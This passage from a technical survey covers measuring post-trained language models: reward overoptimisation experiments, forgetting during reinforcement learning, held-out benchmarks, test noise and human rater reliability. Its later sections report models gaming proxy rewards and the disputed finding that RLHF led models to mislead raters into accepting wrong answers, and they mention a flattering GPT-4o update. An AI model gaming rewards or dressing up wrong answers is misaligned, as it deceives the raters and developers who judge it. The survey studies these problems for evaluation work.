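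In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and the algorithm favours those that score better than the rest. A model that has trained too long on the same examples gives nearly the same answer every time, so no answer stands out for the algorithm to favour. In the same study, all versions of a DeepSeek model improved with reinforcement learning, so the reversal is not universal.

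If variety is what such models lose, pass@k with a large k should be a better guide than pass@1, and some evidence supports this. *TailSFT* cites Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that pass@k at large k and loss on held-out examples both predicted results after reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning scores did. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports the same pattern in generative models that control robots. Checkpoints with similar pass@1 differed in pass@k at large k, and an earlier checkpoint with higher pass@k did better than the final one after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

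## Experiments on scores that are also training targets

The pretraining algorithm does not use benchmark scores, so a rising score is fairly direct evidence that the model is improving. In post-training, the algorithm trains the model to raise a score, which may come from a program that checks answers, a model judge, or a reward model trained on people's side-by-side comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers often monitor the run with the same score or a similar one. If it rises, the model may be giving better answers, or it may have learned to give answers that the scorer overrates.

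### Gold and proxy rewards

Telling these two explanations apart requires people's real preferences at many points in training, which would be very expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score was always marked as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

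The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance between the optimised model and the starting model. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling,

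KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The starting model has a gold score of zero, and the fitted curves are

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how fast the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β).

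With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 answers per question. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66 and requires generating 6,000 times as many answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Its predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation did less damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold score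 was about the same with or without the penalty.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The trend is clear only as an average over many questions.

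Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, for the same reason that the best of several checkpoints looks better than it is, but it never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the answers become less like those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes the fall to the shift in the model's answers. Its method retrains the reward model in stages, reweighting the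 existing comparisons to suit the current model's answers, and led to a higher final reward without any new labels.

Using a simulated person as the judge gave Gao and colleagues cheap, consistent labels, so they could measure whole curves. Their experiment showed that optimising hard against a learned copy of a judge can lower the original judge's score, and that a larger copy or more data delays the decline. It didn't show where the score would peak if real people were the judges. The judge and its copy had the same kind of architecture and may share blind spots that people lack. The judge's labels also contained no disagreement, and the setup leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want.

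### The pattern in newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain rose linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but √M fitted much worse (0.803). Returns to more data therefore diminish sharply, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only a quarter.

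Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each extra unit of divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The result held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and did not use reinforcement learning or human preferences.

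The pattern also appears in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

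In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model judge checks one by one. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of test questions. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600. The reward on the training questions averaged about 95 percent late in that run, so a team that watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

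A judge that is always too strict or too lenient would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge wrongly accepted and found signs of template-like shortcuts. When they randomly left out about half of the criteria at each training step, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Stopping the original run near its peak would have preserved more of the score, and the team could have used the stronger judge to find that peak.

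Training on a score may harm a model from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the training reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and newly answered only 4 correctly. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

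*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why the true score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as optimisation raises the proxy score. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation produces. Monitoring should therefore include, from early on, a judge that plays no part in the reward. Otherwise, users may be the first to notice a problem, as they were with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

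### Losses in other skills

Training a model on a reward can weaken skills that the reward does not measure. In 2022, OpenAI found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered some of the lost performance by mixing pretraining updates into reinforcement learning.

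Most later studies of such losses compare finished models from different developers, so many things vary at once. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, through every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They found that excessive pretraining and post-training bring diminishing returns, and that continued pretraining on a specialised subject causes forgetting unless developers take steps to limit it.

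An average score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out lost ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted lost and gained questions separately for nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. They also corrected for guessing. If a model gets a share a of k-option questions right, and guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The share of questions lost by luck alone is then

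(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions stays at 70 percent, but it now misses 100 questions it used to get right, offset by 100 new correct answers. The formula attributes 30 of the 100 losses to luck, which leaves 70 as real losses. Some of those 70 could still be noise, because the formula does not correct for questions that the model answers only fairly reliably.

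Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Instruction tuning and reasoning training clearly improved maths, while the largest losses were in knowledge and culture. Some of the measured losses came from answer format rather than forgetting, because certain models trained on code wrote their multiple-choice answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found more from supervised fine-tuning. The second result is probably the better comparison of the two methods, because that study applied both to the same starting models.

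Scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think show how much a single model can gain and lose between stages:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
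| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the score for following precise instructions but lowered the AlpacaEval chat score to its level after supervised fine-tuning. The PopQA score also fell. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation between repeated tests of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on PopQA, so neither decline is likely to be noise. AlpacaEval relies on a model judge, however, and people might not have noticed the same decline.

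Reinforcement learning can also undo progress on the very tasks it is training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, split each improvement into two parts. For every problem, they compared the model's best success rate so far with its initial rate and its current one:

attained gain = average of (best so far − initial)

unrecovered loss = average of (best so far − current)

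The overall improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points. Sampling error tends to inflate the best score so far, which inflates both the attained gain and the unrecovered loss.

The model learns only from problems on which some of its answers score higher than others. Shen and colleagues suggest that it forgets because this set of problems shifts as the model changes. To test whether this shift matters, they collected the better answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons.

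Replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's unrecovered loss to 4.5 points and raised its final accuracy from 34.4 to 41.3 percent. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning largely stalled within 150 steps because the model had forgotten solutions and no longer produced any correct answers to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 31.8 percent, compared with 58.6 percent with replay. A team that recorded each checkpoint's results on every problem could see this kind of loss while the average was still rising.

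### Tuning on some tests and holding back others

The main defence against fitting a model to its tests is to make decisions with one set of benchmarks and check them with another. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a post-training project that did this for each skill. The team used development benchmarks to choose data and methods, then scored the resulting checkpoints on unseen ones. The unseen tests are mostly harder, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. The table gives the change in points from supervised fine-tuning to the final model.

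| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Maths (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
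| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests, but in maths most of them did not. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.3 points on the development test and almost nothing on the unseen one. The team suspected that formatting was the cause. The development test often calls for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the models had begun to use it everywhere, which interfered with both their reasoning and the scoring program. *Tulu 3* concludes that the later stages still improved coding on the unseen test, but only the larger model improved. The smaller model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4 percent, a difference of only about six of the 148 problems.

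The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 percent on IFEval, which tests 25 kinds of precise instruction, and 24.3 percent on IFEval-OOD, which tests 52 new kinds. The team attributes the gap to overfitting, and other developers' models showed a similar gap. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since some of the new instructions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, are plainly harder.

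Removing parts of the training data gave a better test. Without a set of synthetic examples built around invented personas, the IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6 percent, while the score on the unseen test barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. The model had mostly learned IFEval's own instructions from those examples. Removing the maths data lowered the score by 8 points on the development test and 9 on the unseen one, so the model had learned a more general skill from that data.

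The institute kept the practice for Olmo 3. While extending the model to longer inputs, the team tuned on the RULER benchmark and held back another, HELMET. On the longest inputs, the 32-billion-parameter base model trailed Mistral Small 3.1 by 9.1 points on RULER but by only 0.2 on HELMET. If tuning had inflated Olmo 3's RULER score, the gap should have been larger on HELMET, but it was smaller.

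New editions of a contest provide another kind of unseen test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. They tested reinforcement-learned models against the models they started from, averaging ten runs:

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR, 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
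| Oat-Zero, 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |

These differences have standard errors of roughly 2 points, so two of the three improvements did not carry over to the new problems. A new edition, like any held-out test, stays useful only while the team does not act on its scores.

### Why 30 problems are too few

AIME is popular for monitoring reinforcement learning because its answers are easy to check, but each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, one problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. A model whose answers vary between runs can gain or lose a problem or two without any change to its parameters.

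Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, which determines the random choices made while sampling answers. They report that the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure must be the difference between the best and worst runs, because a score based on independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their main results, most of the standard deviations on AIME are between 2 and 8 points. One model's AIME 2024 score also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, so a team that moves its tests to other machines during a training run may see scores change for reasons unrelated to training.

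These errors are as large as many published gains. The reported improvements for Open-RS, a group of small models trained by reinforcement learning, were 10 to 15 percent on contest problems. In the repeated tests, its three versions scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 percent for the model they started from. The risk of mistaking an error for a gain is even greater when a team chooses between neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

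Sampling several answers to each problem and averaging the results helps. If one answer per problem gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points, 8 answers should give 1.7 and 32 should give 0.8. Later measurements are broadly in line with this:

- With 8 answers per problem, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME 2024. Its pass@8 score varied much more, by 5.5 points.
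- With 16 answers, *TGRL* (2026) found deviations of typically 1 to 4 points on AIME and AMC.
- With 32 answers, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024, and treats differences of a point or less as noise.

Averaging takes a lot of compute with reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues used 10 to 20 percent of their compute for evaluation while developing the post-training recipe for Olmo 3. Averaging also cannot make 30 problems represent mathematics in general. *CircuitLens* (2026) leaves AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 out of its main analysis because they are so small, yet it bases one finding on a 1.6-point difference on AIME 2024, which has no more problems than either.

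As in pretraining, crediting a gain to the training method also takes several complete runs with different seeds. The number needed for each method is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between complete runs and δ is the gain to be detected. According to *What Broke & Why*, a gain of 2 points needs about 100 runs per method and a gain of 5 points needs 16, which corresponds to a σ of about 5 points. Other setups may be steadier. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a deviation of only 0.3 points, though from just three runs. The variation between checkpoints of one run is not a substitute for σ, since it leaves out whatever differs from one run to the next.

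## Studies of human raters

Teams can use automated scores to narrow a training run down to a few promising checkpoints, but they need human raters to find out which checkpoints people prefer. The ratings depend heavily on who the raters are, what the team asks them and how long they have to decide.

### Running a rating round

The team first draws a sample of prompts and has every version of the model answer the same ones. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of machine translation, found that a fixed number of ratings ranked systems more accurately when the researchers spread them over many documents, with three consecutive sentences from each. Rankings also improved when the same person rated every system's version of a passage, because raters differ in severity and a checkpoint assigned to the strictest rater would look worse than it was.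 Among six professionals who rated translations from Chinese, the most lenient gave penalties 29 percent below the average and the strictest 26 percent above it.

Next, the team hides which model wrote each answer and shuffles the order. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared AI answers with answers from real users of a discussion platform, in random order and without knowing which was which. Shuffling reduces the effect of habits such as reading the first answer more carefully.

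Written guidelines tell raters what each score means. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means the text needs only light proofreading. Clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a better interface reduced the average gap between two raters' scores for the same passage from 15.9 points under an older procedure to 13.4. The translators also marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8 and took 11 percent longer.

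Raters may also need practice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation with AI, the 36 graduate students completed several trial batches of five samples before their ratings counted. Each batch took 20 to 30 minutes.

Teams usually collect several ratings per item and take the average or the majority vote. If each rater is independently right 70 percent of the time, the majority vote is right 78 percent of the time with three raters and 84 percent with five. But if most raters tend to make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake more frequent. If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 35 percent of the time.

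Researchers can check that raters are paying attention by including items with an obvious answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) sometimes replaced one of two responses with a response to a different prompt, and raters marked the replacement down more than 97 percent of the time. Repeating items tests whether raters are consistent. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation in Nigerian languages, scattered repeats of five items through each survey, which lengthened it from 600 ratings to only 630. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs of responses in reverse order, and every new rating was within a point of the original on a five-point scale.

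Repeated items and batch records can also reveal drift, a gradual or sudden change in a rater's standards. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label passages from research papers as annoying or not. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the original label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second person labelled two consecutive batches on different days, and their rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 jumped from 5.6 percent in one to 10.0 percent in the next but was flat within each batch.

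A team that had an old checkpoint rated in the first batch and a new one in the second would have concluded that the new one was nearly twice as annoying. Teams can avoid this error by mixing outputs from both checkpoints in the same batch, so that any drift in the ratings affects both.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who choose labels at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

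κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted 25 outputs of a language model into "corrected" and "not corrected". They agreed on 84 percent, or 21 outputs, and used "corrected" 13 and 11 times. Only one table fits those figures:

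| | Second rater: corrected | Second rater: not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: corrected | 10 | 3 |
| First rater: not corrected | 1 | 11 |

By chance, both would choose "corrected" with probability 13/25 × 11/25, or 0.229, and "not corrected" with probability 12/25 × 14/25, or 0.269. So p_e is 0.498, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or 0.68.

Kappa falls when one label is rare. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), two raters agreed on 83.3 percent of items, but their kappa was only 0.43. They seldom used one of the two labels, so chance would have produced about 71 percent agreement. An alternative measure that always sets chance agreement at 50 percent gives 0.67. For something as rare as a serious safety violation, the full table of both raters' labels is more useful than either number because it shows how many violations both raters found.

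Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters judged how similar two responses were. Their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle rating scales and more than two raters. High agreement does not mean that raters are right, since people who share a bias will agree with one another.

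### Weekly comparisons at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how human ratings were used in training. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn, they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model (also called a reward model), then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to score well on it.

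For about the last five weeks of the project, the team retrained both models roughly once a week and gave the new assistant to the crowdworkers. It often deployed several versions at once, so the same conversations provided both training data and comparisons between versions. The team converted these comparisons to Elo ratings.

This phase produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. That is close to the 4,900 needed to detect a win rate of 52 percent, but the comparisons were spread over several versions, and some paired two responses from the same version. The weekly figures were therefore enough to detect large improvements but not small ones.

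The human comparisons also provided a check on the preference model. A gain of one unit in its score should mean a gain of 174 Elo points, or a win rate of 73 percent. The crowdworkers' ratings rose during reinforcement learning, but they did not match these predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the assistant's responses becoming unlike those the preference model was trained on. Gao and colleagues later studied the same problem with simulated judges.

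To test whether the weekly updates helped, the team trained two assistants on equal amounts of comparison data. One dataset came entirely from the earliest models, and the other came in equal parts from early, intermediate and weekly updated models. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that newer comparisons were more useful than additional old ones.

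The long-term trend is harder to interpret because the group of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. Their expectations may have changed too. The gaps between models were smaller than in an earlier Anthropic study, and one explanation Bai and colleagues consider is that the crowdworkers had got used to better models.

Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than the accuracy of their ratings. On about 320 comparisons, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63 percent of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 if both groups picked each side equally often. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work, even though the team had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

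Comparisons also seem to have become harder as the assistants improved. The final preference model predicted 74 percent of the crowdworkers' choices between responses from the earliest models, 70 percent for the intermediate models and 67 percent for the models updated weekly. Better responses may differ more subtly, or people may choose between them less consistently.

More recent developer accounts that report the number of raters and the time taken tend to describe much smaller efforts. *F-Actor* (2026), which presents a model for spoken conversation, used human raters to confirm the results of a model judge. Twelve computer science researchers each rated 60 samples, drawn from the two best versions of the model and a set of reference dialogues, with three people rating each dialogue. Sessions averaged 56 minutes, or about 11 hours in total. The paper cites this as a reason to rely on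 automated scores for routine testing. Anthropic could keep its weekly schedule because the ratings were also its training data, which it would have had to collect anyway.

### What raters get wrong

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained people whether a person or a model had written each of five short texts. People were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from its successor, GPT-3. Even with GPT-3, people answered "definitely" about half the time.

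The researchers read 150 of the explanations for the GPT-3 answers. Comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content, and people cited the same features as evidence for opposite conclusions. Another 1,170 people first received brief training, but the best training method raised accuracy to only 55 percent.

Newer research suggests that practice helps where brief training does not. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people sorted articles by whether a person or a model had written them. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing recognised 57 percent of the AI articles but mistook about half of the human ones for AI. Five people who often used the models for writing recognised 93 percent of the AI articles and mistook about 3 percent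 of the human ones for AI. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included text from several models.

However, the vote hid one rater's poor results on the later tests. This rater recognised at least 87 percent of AI articles in each of the first three tests, but only 17 percent of those written by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human. A rater who has learned to recognise one model's text can be useless with the next model, which is a particular risk when the model changes every week. Recognising AI text is also a different skill from judging its quality.

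Freitag and colleagues found that raters' expertise also affects how they judge quality. They had professional translators rescore entries from the 2020 WMT, an annual translation contest, together with professional human translations. The translators marked each error as major, usually worth 5 penalty points, or minor, usually worth 1. They ranked one human translation from Chinese second of ten, behind another human translation, while the contest's crowdworkers had ranked it last of nine. The two groups' rankings were negatively correlated.

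Those two tests differed in several ways. For example, the contest's crowdworkers gave each sentence a single score and compared it with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers ranked the same human translation seventh, while the professionals ranked it second. The crowdworkers also seem to have missed most of the difference in quality among translations into German. Their average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

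*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports a similar split between experts and crowdworkers outside translation. An automatic scorer agreed more closely with the experts, as some automated metrics did in the translation study.

Hosking and colleagues studied how confident wording affects human raters. They instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid the instructions from the raters, and had one group of crowdworkers mark errors while another rated overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

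Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that confident wording raised the ratings. The researchers' check is better evidence, although they knew what they were looking for. In a later, more qualitative study, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were also more satisfied with long, detailed answers that had many references, even when the answers' credibility was doubtful.

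### The dispute over misleading answers

If people reward confident mistakes, a model trained on their preferences might learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. They had 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judge 250 answers from each model before and after reinforcement learning. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten.

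For the passages, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on judgements of arguments about similar passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the passages and by 14.3 points in programming, but the models were correct only slightly more often, if at all. The table gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

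| Reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

In programming, the false-positive rate rose by 18.3 points.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that ordinary training produces this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so it learns to give convincing answers instead.

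The critics reran the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the model's passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the training with the other reward model or the programming experiment, in which the program had cut off about a third of the problems.

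In a reply published with *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say such shortening is common in training software. They say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

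The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models misleading, but it doesn't overturn the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. A developer whose reward model lacks the information to check an answer could get the same result, and the approval ratings would look like progress.

### Experts, tools and narrower questions

Critics of such studies often reply that the raters were the wrong people, or had the wrong tools or questions. The strongest evidence is for using better raters. Professional translators and crowdworkers gave different rankings on the same scale, and experienced users of language models recognised AI text that other people could not. Expertise helps only as far as the expert's knowledge extends, as shown by the reader who was fooled by o1-pro.

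Tools reduce errors only if raters have the time and a reason to use them, and they have helped less than one might expect. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests, yet they accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program can pass simple tests but fail on harder inputs. Anthropic's crowdworkers could presumably have found the dead links by clicking them.

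Narrower questions also give mixed results. Hosking and colleagues asked raters yes-or-no questions about ten specific kinds of error, and found that factual errors affected overall ratings much less than refusals did. But the crowdworkers misled by confident wording were answering one of these narrow questions. They also marked responses to the wrong prompt as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their general impression of a response apparently affected their answers to every question about it.

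For translation, Freitag and colleagues found that professionals who gave a single score and professionals who marked individual errors ranked the systems in nearly the same order. They recommend marking errors when systems are close in quality, and cite two systems whose scores differed by 0.04 points on the single scale but by more when raters marked errors (0.29 points, based on the published scores). These gaps are similar as a share of the full range of results on each scale, at 9 and 12 percent respectively, so the example only weakly supports the advice. Marking errors also shows developers what to fix.

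Experts can rate outputs faster when they see several together. When Zouhar and colleagues showed translators three translations at once instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between raters fell from 20 points to 17. However, the translators were no more consistent with their own earlier scores.

Pay and time vary widely with the task:

| Study | Raters | Task | Pay or time |
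|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 780 untrained people | Judge five short texts | $1.25 in total |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | 428 experienced crowdworkers | Compare two interfaces | $16 an hour |
| Russell and colleagues | 9 freelancers | Judge an article and explain why | $2 an article |
| Wen and colleagues | 35 readers | Check an answer about a passage | $1.50 to $3, up to 3 minutes |
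| Wen and colleagues | 10 programmers | Check a program | $1 to $9, up to 10 minutes |

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) had three people judge each pair of interfaces. At its rate of $16 an hour, 4,900 three-minute comparisons would cost about $3,900, excluding fees and with only one rating per comparison. At ten minutes each, they would take 817 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. Few teams could afford that every week, and programmers usually charge more.

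### When the model knows more than the rater

Suppose a model gives correct answers with probability c, and raters accept correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. The approval rate is then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80 percent of the correct answers and 41 percent of the wrong ones. They then approve 60.5 percent of all answers. If their approval of wrong answers rises to 65 percent, as it did in one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, overall approval rises to 72.5 percent. The model appears to have improved by 12 points, although it is still correct half the time.

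A team that knows t and f can correct for this:

c = (approval − f) / (t − f)

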